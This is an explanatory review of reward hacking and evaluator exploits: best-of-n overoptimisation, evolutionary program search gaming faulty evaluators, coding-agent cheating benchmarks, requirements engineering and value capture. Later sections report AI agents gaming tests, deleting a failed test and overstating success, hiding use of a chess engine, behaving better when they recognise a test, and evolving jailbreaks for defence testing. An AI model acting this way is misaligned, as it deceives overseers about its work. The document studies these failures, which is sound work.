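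Like any test of high scorers, this one can't rule out a decline when n is larger than the pool of answers tested. In simulations with a heavy-tailed error, raising the overall correlation between proxy and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 only moved the peak in true reward from n = 12 to n = 32. Even with the better proxy, true reward at n = 512 was 0.3 standard deviations below its peak.

A test on real reward models used a public collection with 32 answers to each of about 500 questions per task. Four language models wrote the answers, and the five tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gave 65 combinations.

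Tail excess among the top four of the 32 answers was negative in only six combinations, all in programming. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in just one of the six, peaking at n = 2 and losing 5.9 points by n = 32. In three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32. The evidence for a decline was weaker in the remaining two. Wrong programs near the top of the ranking looked polished. They were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to describe what the code does, but less likely to include examples or checks.

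Gui and colleagues then used half the questions to decide whether to limit n and the other half to measure the effect. Where tail excess was negative, they set n to the value that had worked best in the first half; otherwise they left it at 32. Limiting n this way gained an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.85 points across all 65. Soft best-of-n, tuned on the same half, gained 9.2 and 0.7 points, so the two methods were practically equal.

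Tail excess worked very well as a warning sign. Given one case where limiting n clearly helped and one where it didn't, it ranked them correctly 98.3 per cent of the time. But ordinary ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one, did so 97.2 per cent of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. In the six bad combinations, ranking accuracy was between 39 and 54 per cent, which is about chance or worse. These proxies were poor overall, rather than good proxies that failed only among the highest-scoring answers, so the data offer little evidence on whether tail excess can detect that kind of failure. They offer even less on where a decline starts, because the best n was 1 or 2 in all six.

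In a separate experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, and four reward models scored them. In normal use, no reward model showed a statistically clear decline in the accuracy of its top-scored answers as the number of answers to choose from (n) rose to 256. One reward model did show a decline when it was given the answers without the question. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. The decline was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unfamiliar layout may have caused the decline, rather than the missing question.

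This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues, who found declines on GSM8K with every reward model they plotted, including one that Gui and colleagues also used. But Yu and colleagues went up to a larger n and used a different language model to write the answers. The choice of language model can decide the result. The reward model that peaked at n = 2 had a tail excess of +13 points on programs written by Llama 3 8B and −13 points on programs written by Claude 3 Haiku. A reward model or value of n that is safe with one language model may therefore be unsafe with another, so a developer who changes the language model has to repeat the test.

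### What each rule has to know in advance

Most of these methods need true scores at some stage, but the method in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses only the proxy scores to estimate how heavy their upper tail is. It favours answers with high proxy scores more strongly when the tail is light than when it is heavy. The paper reports better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests.

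| Rule | What the developer must supply | Use of true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson, tuned | A sample of answers from the same model and task | To find the best n |
| Soft best-of-n | The same, and a value for n | To find the best λ |
| Caution | Typical answers, access to the reward model's internal signals, and a weight for the penalty | None for training, but useful for choosing the weight |
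| Tail excess with a limit on n | A sample of answers from the same model and task | To detect the problem and set the limit |
| Best-of-Tails | The proxy scores | None |

Caution depends on true scores more than it appears to. On GSM8K, any penalty weight from 0.6 to 1 (the penalty alone) gave about 80 per cent accuracy or more at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward score to the penalty halved accuracy at n = 512, and a developer would have needed some correct answers to know to leave the reward score out.

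Proxy scores may also be limited in what they can reveal by themselves. Two reward models can produce identical sets of scores even if one gives its highest scores to the best answers and the other gives them to the worst. When Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores as a warning sign, it did worse than guessing. Their measure was cruder than the one in *Best-of-Tails*, however, and their data didn't allow a direct comparison.

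*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) notes that HedgeTune's settings are specific to each dataset, so each new dataset needs its own true scores.

How much this matters depends on the source of the true scores. Half of the collection that Gui and colleagues used is about 8,000 answers per task. A computer can easily check that many programs or sums, but a person taking three minutes on each would need 400 hours. Khalaf and colleagues had ten million gold scores, which only a model could have supplied. For tuning in practice, they suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as the judge. The developer then finds the n that is best according to that judge, which for the riddle would have meant choosing the pothole.

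## First-hand reports: automated program search and its evaluators

A computer can run a program and measure what it does, so candidate programs can be scored without a person. AlphaEvolve and similar systems use a language model to write candidates and keep the ones that score best, often running for days without anyone reading the code. The evaluator that scores the candidates is also a program, and people who run these searches report many winners that scored well because of a mistake in the evaluator.

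### How the search works

A person first supplies a simple program that already does the job (the seed), an evaluator that returns a score, and a written description of the task. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a high-scoring program from an archive, which at first contains only the seed, and puts it into a prompt along with a few other good programs.
2. The language model proposes a change, usually as a piece of text to find in the program and a piece to put in its place.
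3. The evaluator runs the changed program. To save time, it often begins with a quick test and runs the full one only on programs that do well.
4. The archive stores the program and its score, so the program can become a parent in later rounds.

Many systems divide the archive into "islands", populations that develop separately and occasionally exchange programs. This keeps one early success from crowding out every other approach.

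The main difference from best-of-n is that later candidates are edits of earlier winners. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by comparing three such systems with independent sampling, in which the same model writes every program from the task description alone. The cost of running a language model depends on the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and writes. One evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, because its prompt contained earlier programs.

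With equal token budgets, evolution won by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it won by 23 to 28 per cent. These margins probably understate evolution's advantage, since the evolved programs were still improving when the comparison ended. They also depend on the language model, and with a different one the average advantage on three engineering tasks was 30 per cent.

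Evolutionary search also spreads errors, because a program that exploits the evaluator becomes a parent of later candidates, whereas in best-of-n it is a single bad candidate. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

### Scores for work that nobody checked

One run was supposed to find a good order for 300 database transactions, and the score was the number processed per unit of time. The winning program scheduled three transactions and left out the other 297. It scored about five times as high as the best program from independent sampling. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, the advantage shrank to 2 per cent.

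*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with OpenEvolve, a free system modelled on AlphaEvolve. A language model stores data about every token it reads, and for a long text these data can take up more memory than the model itself. The programs had to decide which tokens' data to keep, and were scored on how well the model then did on tasks about the text. In the final test, the programs were supposed to discard 88 per cent of the data. Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with all the data.

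Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious and checked which tokens the programs kept. Both kept all of them. The original code put the k most useful tokens at the end of a list and returned the last k. The language model had deleted the five characters that select the last k, so the programs returned the whole list, and the evaluator didn't check its length. With the five characters restored, one program scored 68.2, about as well as existing methods, and the other scored 27.0.

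No working program could realistically have beaten this one, because discarding most of the data nearly always reduces accuracy. The deletion looks more like a typing mistake than a trick, and selection alone was enough to make the program win.

The same thing happened in a longer run. After 1,073 rounds, the best program scored 90.7 and did compress the memory. By round 1,264, a program that kept everything had scored 95.6, and the search discarded the earlier one. This time the fault was in a function marked off limits by comments in the code. The standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the software that applied the changes ignored them.

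The repaired evaluator rejects a program, instead of giving it a low score, if it returns the wrong number of tokens, lists a token twice or lists one that doesn't exist. This is in line with Google Cloud's advice to keep correctness outside the score. Poudel and colleagues' best policy scored 84.6 in the final test, and most of its quality came from human work. People chose new measurements for the programs to use and wrote a new seed that scored about 91.2 at a slightly milder compression. Evolution raised this to 91.4.

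*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, to test the team's defences. Some early top-scoring prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator scored the missing response as a successful attack. Scoring it as a failure largely solved the problem.

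Oved and colleagues are unusual in reporting how often such programs win. For each task, they checked the best program from up to 120 runs.

| Task | What the evaluator wrongly accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Copying data between cloud regions | A plan that sent nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Copying data between cloud regions | A plan with false prices | 2 of 113 |
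| Serving requests to a language model | Answering 2 per cent of the requests | 22 of 120 |
| Two geometry problems | Nothing | 0 of 120 each |

The geometry evaluators had no such failures because they check the whole result, for instance that every point lies inside the triangle.

Even at a rate of 3 in 120, a team that keeps the best of forty independent runs has a 64 per cent chance of getting an exploit. The rate also depends on the language model that writes the programs. With a different model, all 118 winning programs that Oved and colleagues checked on the transaction task scheduled every transaction.

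### Figures that the candidate supplies

Some evaluators check the work but rely on numbers from the program under test. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) used a language model to design cache policies. A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer is likely to need again, and its policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. The paper tested the policies in a simulator called libCacheSim.

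Each policy keeps records about every stored object and reports the records' size to the simulator. After fifty rounds, several policies, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let in more objects than the cache had room for, which raised the share of requests the cache could serve. The effect is larger when objects are small. If each object takes 100 bytes, the simulated cache holds 21 per cent more of them than it should, compared with 0.6 per cent more if each takes 4,096 bytes.

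After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the reports by hand, the best policy still did 1.2 to 13.7 per cent better than discarding the oldest object, an improvement comparable to that of several policies designed by people.

They also let a coding agent, a language model that can inspect and edit files by itself, change the simulator's code in ten separate attempts. Four of the ten results altered internal counters that a policy should only read. One contained a memory error that testing never triggered.

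One way to prevent all this is to give the language model less to edit. When it could only choose which of eight preselected objects to discard, none of its programs broke the simulator's rules, but they hardly improved on the rule that had preselected the objects. Vulcan is a compromise in which the language model writes only the formula for the decision, in a restricted programming language, and trusted code keeps the records. Some of the resulting policies halved the share of failed requests on particular workloads. A tight constraint on the search can therefore exclude good designs along with the exploits, so how tightly to constrain it is also a design decision.

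The false prices in the table are another case of the same fault. The simulator calculated the cost of a plan from network data in the program's output, even though the simulator had the real network. Running the program again reproduced the false price exactly, so Oved and colleagues could find it only by comparing the network in the output with the real one.

A program can also pass by reusing a correct answer left in the evaluator's memory. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels, which are short programs for graphics chips, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found a very fast kernel that did not do the full calculation. The evaluator had first run a standard program to get the correct answer, and this answer was still in the memory that the new kernel received for its own output. A kernel that left that memory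 unchanged could pass the check in almost no time. Running the new kernel first or clearing the memory beforehand exposes the error. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem and tightened its evaluator.

### Conditions tested at a limited number of points

Mathematical evaluators can also fail if they only approximate the condition that a solution must meet. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, tried on 67 problems, sometimes exploited such approximations instead of solving the problem. This happened, for example, when the evaluator tested only selected points for a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative.

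Suppose that the evaluator checks that a function is never negative by testing it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of these points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them and is negative on half the interval. Drela's airfoils had the same problem, with one bump for each tested condition and more drag in between. A mathematician can fix this by proving a limit on how fast the function can change, which a wing designer usually can't do. If the function can't fall by more than 0.01 between neighbouring points, a value of at least 0.01 at every tested point guarantees that it is never negative.

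### A disappointing result without an exploit

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals. The search generated and tested about 2,500 designs, starting from a common type called an attention probe. Each design's score was a weighted average of its missed attacks and false alarms.

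On separate test data, the weighted error fell from 3.53 to 2.53 per cent, a smaller improvement than expected from the scores during the search. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the gap to noise, because training the same probe from different random starting values gives different scores. They think a large early gain in the search was mostly luck. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, which they reduced by training each candidate several times.

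Another likely reason, visible in their detailed results, is that the score left out two of the tests: false alarms on long harmless prompts, and known jailbreaks that the probe misses. The table compares the starting type of probe with two of the winners, in per cent.

| Test | Attention probe | Early winner | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
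| False alarms on long harmless prompts (left out of the score) | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Known jailbreaks missed (left out of the score) | 2.4 | 42.3 | 11.3 |
| Weighted error over all tests | 3.53 | 2.87 | 2.53 |

Both omitted qualities got worse, as the model of omitted attributes predicts. But the trade-off was avoidable, since a probe that Kramár and colleagues designed themselves missed only 2.4 per cent of the known jailbreaks and had a similar overall error. The final winner also missed fewer jailbreaks than the attention probe in a second set, which Gemini wrote for the test (28 per cent against 43).

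Kramár and colleagues recommend first running a short search and tracking extra measurements that it doesn't optimise. If these improve less than the score, the team looks for the reason and repairs the evaluator before starting a longer search. They say surprising failures were common and building a good evaluator took a lot of work. That work reduces the time saved by automation, though a repaired evaluator can be reused in many later searches.

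### What collections of anecdotes can show

Stories like these circulated among researchers long before language models could program. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many co-authors collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one case from the 1990s, a search was designing a system to brake landing aircraft, and strong forces on the aircraft were supposed to lower the score. But the simulator recorded extremely large numbers as zero because it couldn't store them, so the search got a perfect score with brakes that would have destroyed the aircraft. In another case, a search had to repair a faulty sorting program. The resulting program always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it contained nothing out of order.

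A successor paper, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 accounts from machine learning, 16 of them new. Some are useful surprises. One search program proposed experiments in quantum optics that researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a type of move on the fifth line of the board that players had learned to use only on the third or fourth. Some observers thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

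A discovery like this is hard to distinguish from an exploit at first, because both are high-scoring candidates that no expert would have proposed. The AlphaGo case was easy to settle because the rules of Go determine who has won, and winning was all anyone wanted from the move. To settle the brake case, someone had to work out the force by hand. A team that rejected every strange design would avoid the fatal brake but also lose the optical experiments.

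We can't estimate from these collections how often searches go wrong. The editors chose accounts because they were surprising or instructive, and nobody counted the ordinary searches. The 26 accounts could come from a hundred projects or a hundred thousand. The collections also omit exploits that nobody noticed, which biases them in the other direction.

A larger collection doesn't solve this. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and classifies 6 per cent of them as reward hacking. The site describes the complaints as unverified, and the share of tasks that involved reward hacking can't be calculated from them because the number of tasks that agents completed without a complaint is unknown. Such collections do provide a list of mechanisms to test for. For example, an engineer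 who has read about the empty list knows to check the length of the output.

### How often coding agents cheat

To measure how often systems cheat, researchers need a fixed set of tasks and a record of every attempt. Several groups have measured this for coding agents, which have more ways to cheat than a program in an evolutionary search because they can often read or change the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent.

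In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

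| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a press account of the same test.

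The results support the claim about the two companies better than a general claim that newer models cheat less. Gray Swan compared models with each other and didn't track changes over time. It published results for Gemini 4 Hydrogen in the same month as those for GPT-6.2 Astra, yet Hydrogen's rate is 23 times as high. Small differences among the top models also mean little, because there were only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would average 0.8 per cent.

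A low rate could also mean that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In a quick experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) used an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating and added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if a model can identify benchmarks without being told, its measured rate will be lower than its rate in ordinary use, and developers can't correct for this by running the same benchmark more often.

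Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of work for a skilled person, before a model fails half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers the second figure far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. It also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of the models didn't admit it when asked.

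Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial tests, though someone still has to judge each case. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 per cent of them, the agent severely overstated its success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. The 2 per cent rate covers only severe cases of one behaviour, so it can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's figures.

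Most of these studies test agents alone, but agents increasingly work in groups. In late November 2026, Newsroom America reported on Harvard-affiliated research in which 94 per cent of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4 per cent of agents that saw only legitimate work.

The research on coding agents may also apply to program search, although it did not study evolutionary archives. Each round of a search shows the language model earlier programs that the evaluator accepted, so an exploit could spread by imitation as well as by selection. A team that repairs its evaluator mid-search should therefore rescore the archive and keep the old exploits out of later prompts.

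## Studies and arguments about whether a goal can be written down in advance

The people who wrote the faulty evaluators for AlphaEvolve and similar systems mostly knew what they wanted but made mistakes turning it into a program. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve before anyone builds it, has studied this step since the 1970s.

### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

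Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a widely used vocabulary in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A requirement, in their sense, is something the customer wants to be true of the world, such as a lift coming when someone presses the button. A specification covers only the signals that the machine receives and sends. It should be "directly implementable", in the words of the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary based on the paper, so a programmer can carry it out without knowing anything about lifts. Domain assumptions connect the two. They describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does, for example that the lift rises when the motor runs. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as

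E, S ⊢ R

where E is the set of assumptions, S the specification and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic, with no further knowledge of the world.

Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses the example of an automatic handbrake, whose program can read the engine speed but can't observe what the driver wants.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The handbrake comes off when, and only when, the driver wants to drive away |
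| Specification | The program sends the release signal when, and only when, the engine-speed reading goes up |
| Assumptions about the equipment | The reading goes up exactly when the engine speeds up, and the brake comes off exactly when the program sends the signal |
| Assumptions about the driver | The engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses it exactly when wanting to drive away |

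If all the assumptions hold, a program that meets the specification also meets the requirement. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. If this happens on a hot day while a driver is parked on a slope with the engine running, the program follows the specification and releases the brake. The carmaker could add an exception for the air conditioning or give the driver a button.

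A real accident with the same structure happened in September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway, killing two of the 70 people on board. The aircraft's spoilers (wing panels that help slow it down) and thrust reversers must not open in flight, so the software allowed them to open only when the aircraft appeared to be on the ground. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers could open only if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each leg. The spoilers could open under the same condition or if the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots.

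The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then neither condition could be met, although the aircraft was already rolling on one leg. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more, because they depended on how fast the wheels were turning. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers assumed the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is false when tyres slide on water. According to the investigators' figures, the assumption about the shock absorbers failed first. According to notes at the University of Bielefeld, the final report named the braking logic as a contributory factor, and one commentator pointed out that Airbus could change either the software or the load needed to close the switch on the landing gear. Changing the load would leave the specification alone and make the assumption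 true more often.

In design search, the assumptions are in the evaluator. A stress limit guarantees a sound shelf only if bending is the only way the arm can fail. The handbrake's assumption fails by coincidence when the air conditioning starts, but a search for the lightest bracket leads to designs that break its assumption, because the arms that buckle are also the lightest.

Nobody can finish the list of assumptions this method requires. Jackson admits that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Van Lamsweerde recommends supposing each assumption false and looking for likely causes. This would identify the air conditioning as a cause if someone present knew how it affects the engine, but a team designing a handbrake has little reason to invite such a person.

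### Wicked problems

The method also begins with a customer who can state the requirement. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel, who taught the science of design at Berkeley, and Melvin Webber, who taught city planning there, argue that public planning has no such customer. They call problems such as poverty, street crime or the route of a motorway "wicked", meaning tricky, and problems such as an equation or a chess puzzle "tame".

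"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (Rittel and Webber, 1973) lists ten properties of wicked problems. The most important for design search is that nobody can state such a problem completely before having ideas for solving it. Someone who blames poverty on a lack of skills will want to measure education, and someone who blames it on illness will want to measure health, so each measure already favours one kind of solution. Planners also have no rule for when to stop, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Every attempt has lasting effects, because a city can't easily undo a motorway it built as a test.

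Rittel and Webber argue that in optimisation, choosing the possible solutions, the constraints and the measure of performance is "the wicked part of the problem". They think this probably matters more than the search for an optimum that follows.

Rittel and Webber exempt mechanical engineering from their claims about planning problems, because a designer there can try various runs without penalty. This exception is the best argument against applying those claims to automated design. Drela, for example, found out which constraints an airfoil needed by looking at unusable results, and each mistake used only some computer time. An engineer may therefore be able to state a problem after a few attempts, even if nobody could have stated it in advance.

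This works only for faults that show up in a trial run. A traffic simulation can predict whether a new motorway will shorten journeys, but not what it will do to the neighbourhoods on either side, unless the model includes them.

The distinction between tame and wicked problems may also partly reflect hindsight. Rittel and Webber count clean water and sewers among the relatively easy problems that professions have solved, but cities argued for years about whether they were needed and who should pay for them.

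### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon described how people manage without a complete objective. He argued that people can't compare all their options and usually don't try. They set an aspiration level, look at the options one after another and take the first that reaches it. They raise the level if good options are easy to find and lower it if they are hard to find. Simon later called this satisficing.

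Satisficing puts less pressure on a proxy than maximising does. Suppose again that one candidate in 100,000 gets a top score through an evaluator error. The best of a million candidates is then almost certainly faulty. If the engineer instead accepts the first candidate that scores in the top 1%, the search ends after about a hundred candidates on average, and the chance of accepting a faulty one is about 1 in 1,000. If the threshold is the top 0.01%, the chance rises to 1 in 10.

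But Simon's reason for satisficing was that comparing options takes effort, and this hardly applies to a program that can check 120 million matrix schemes a day. If the evaluator is exact, stopping at the first adequate scheme only gives up the chance of a better one. The case for stopping early must therefore rest on doubts about the score, and those doubts extend to any threshold set on it. An engineer who accepted any bracket under 100 grams that met the stress limit could still end up with the 74-gram arm that buckles under a bottle of water. Setting a safe threshold requires knowing roughly what a design can achieve without exploiting flaws in the score. And if the engineer raises the aspiration level after every success, satisficing gradually turns into maximising.

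### Value capture

An engineer who revises an objective or decides that a design is good enough needs an idea of the goal that is independent of the score. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can lose that independent idea. Nguyen says value capture occurs when people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, adopt that version unchanged, and let it dominate their decisions.

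Nguyen describes two people on a long holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they hadn't met their daily Fitbit goals. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effect of a magazine's rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, since some schools specialised in research, some in corporate law and some in serving poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school.

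Using a proxy is not value capture if the person stays in control of it. Someone may count steps to feel healthier, check after a few months whether it has worked, and try something else if it hasn't. Nguyen also describes a partial form of value capture, in which people still state their goal in the old terms but apply the metric whenever they have to judge a particular case. Researchers who say they want faster chips but compare placement programs by wirelength may be an example, though a simpler explanation is that wirelength is much quicker to compute.

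Nguyen considers the objection that people often choose value capture. For example, they buy a step counter because it will motivate them, and it does. Nguyen answers that the harm comes from the poor fit between a standard metric and a particular person's life, which consent doesn't improve. An earlier version of the paper argued that value capture violates autonomy, but Nguyen dropped this argument because even autonomous people get many of their values from others.

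A more serious objection is that someone who follows a metric may be responding sensibly to incentives, with values unchanged. Nguyen accepts that some applicants choose the highest-ranked law school because employers look at the rankings. Nguyen's evidence that most applicants cared about rank itself is Espeland and Sauder's study of online discussions, where the two motives are hard to separate. The Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, is a better case. Governments worked hard to improve their rank, although the index's creators had warned at length that it was a gross oversimplification. No concrete reward depended on rank, though prestige is a kind of reward.

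None of these cases involves engineering. If value capture does occur in a design team, the team comes to want the score itself, so it has no reason to make the usual fix of changing the objective when a strange design wins.

### How mathematicians revised their objectives

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how people revise objectives in practice. They gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe access to AlphaEvolve for three months. Some rarely wrote code. Each began with a 45-minute introduction, then worked on problems of their own choosing in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Together they ran more than 2,300 experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed participants after three or four weeks of active use, collected messages from a channel participants shared with the developers, and logged every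 experiment. Two researchers separately sorted the interviews and messages by theme, then compared their results.

Most participants started with a short, rough description and expected to correct it. An assistant program turned the description into a starting program and an evaluator, which the participant could test immediately. Participants rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One participant, whom Bäuerle and colleagues present as typical, began with short runs and started runs of several days only after refining the set-up.

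In one exchange, a participant wanted to cut every edge in a geometric problem with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. The score counted hyperplanes, so it didn't show whether a failed attempt was close. The participant asked for partial scores, but warned that cutting 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A developer suggested allowing missed edges at a high penalty.

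An engineer can work out how high the penalty must be in this case. Suppose the search minimises the number of hyperplanes plus c for each missed edge. One extra hyperplane can always cut a missed edge, so if c is above 1, adding it improves the score. The construction with the best possible score therefore misses no edges. The participant's warning still applies to the search itself, which may spend days on near-solutions that never lead to a complete solution.

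Other revisions closed loopholes. One program exploited a loophole by defining a new type of list and changing what "length" meant for it. Another participant said that when a run seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". AlphaEvolve's interface included a second language model that looked for known loopholes before a run. It caught many, but new ones often appeared during the search.

Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that users typically can't fully describe their objective beforehand and discover it by experiment. Their examples support the narrower claim that some users revise the specification, in Zave and Jackson's terms, but keep the requirement. The participant with the hyperplanes wanted the same thing before and after the conversation, and the one whose program redefined length presumably did too. The clearest sign that the score left out something a user wanted comes from a participant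 who let a search continue after it had found a solution, to see whether simpler ones would emerge.

The study also doesn't report how many of the 2,300 experiments changed the objective, how many exploits occurred, or how participants would have done without the new interface. Its authors helped to build the system, and they note that they studied only one system, that a computer can check many results in this field, and that participants had no strict limits on computing. The study does show experts repeatedly correcting the objective. The information bound in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* does not cover this kind of correction because it assumes that the objective is fixed in advance.

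### A chess test and the meaning of "your ability"

The instructions that a program exploits may be genuinely ambiguous. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested this in November 2026 by repeating an earlier experiment with OpenAI's model Astra. According to the prompt, the model was being evaluated on its ability to play chess against the best algorithms, and only a win would score. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned it in its final answer.

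Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. The next version of the prompt referred to "your own ability" and linked to a definition of it as what one can work out through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines or tools. Astra read it in all five runs, never used the engine and lost every game. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings three times each and gave the five most promising ten new runs each.

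| Wording | Runs in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| Original prompt ("your ability") | 20 of 20 |
| Linked definition, one paragraph long | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" instead of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

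The effect of the wording is real despite the small numbers. If the definition had made no difference, the chance that the five runs without the engine would be exactly the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130. How often Astra would still use the engine with the long definition is much less certain. Even if the rate were 45 per cent, five runs in a row without the engine would happen about one time in twenty. The differences among the shorter wordings could be due to chance.

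The reason the wording mattered is harder to determine. Astra may have misread the original prompt, as Hoang suggests, or it may have recognised the likely intention and ignored it until the prompt made it more explicit. Both explanations predict the same results. Astra may have kept silent about the engine to conceal it, or because it saw nothing worth reporting. Asking fresh copies of the model only whether the original prompt permits an engine would provide more evidence. If most said no, misreading would be a poor explanation.

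The results count against the idea that Astra will do anything to win. With the clearer prompts, it nearly always accepted a loss, and so a score of zero, even though a winning engine was available. Hoang concludes that the original experiment is still somewhat valid, but that a test of cheating should make it easy to distinguish a plausible reading of the task from a clear violation.

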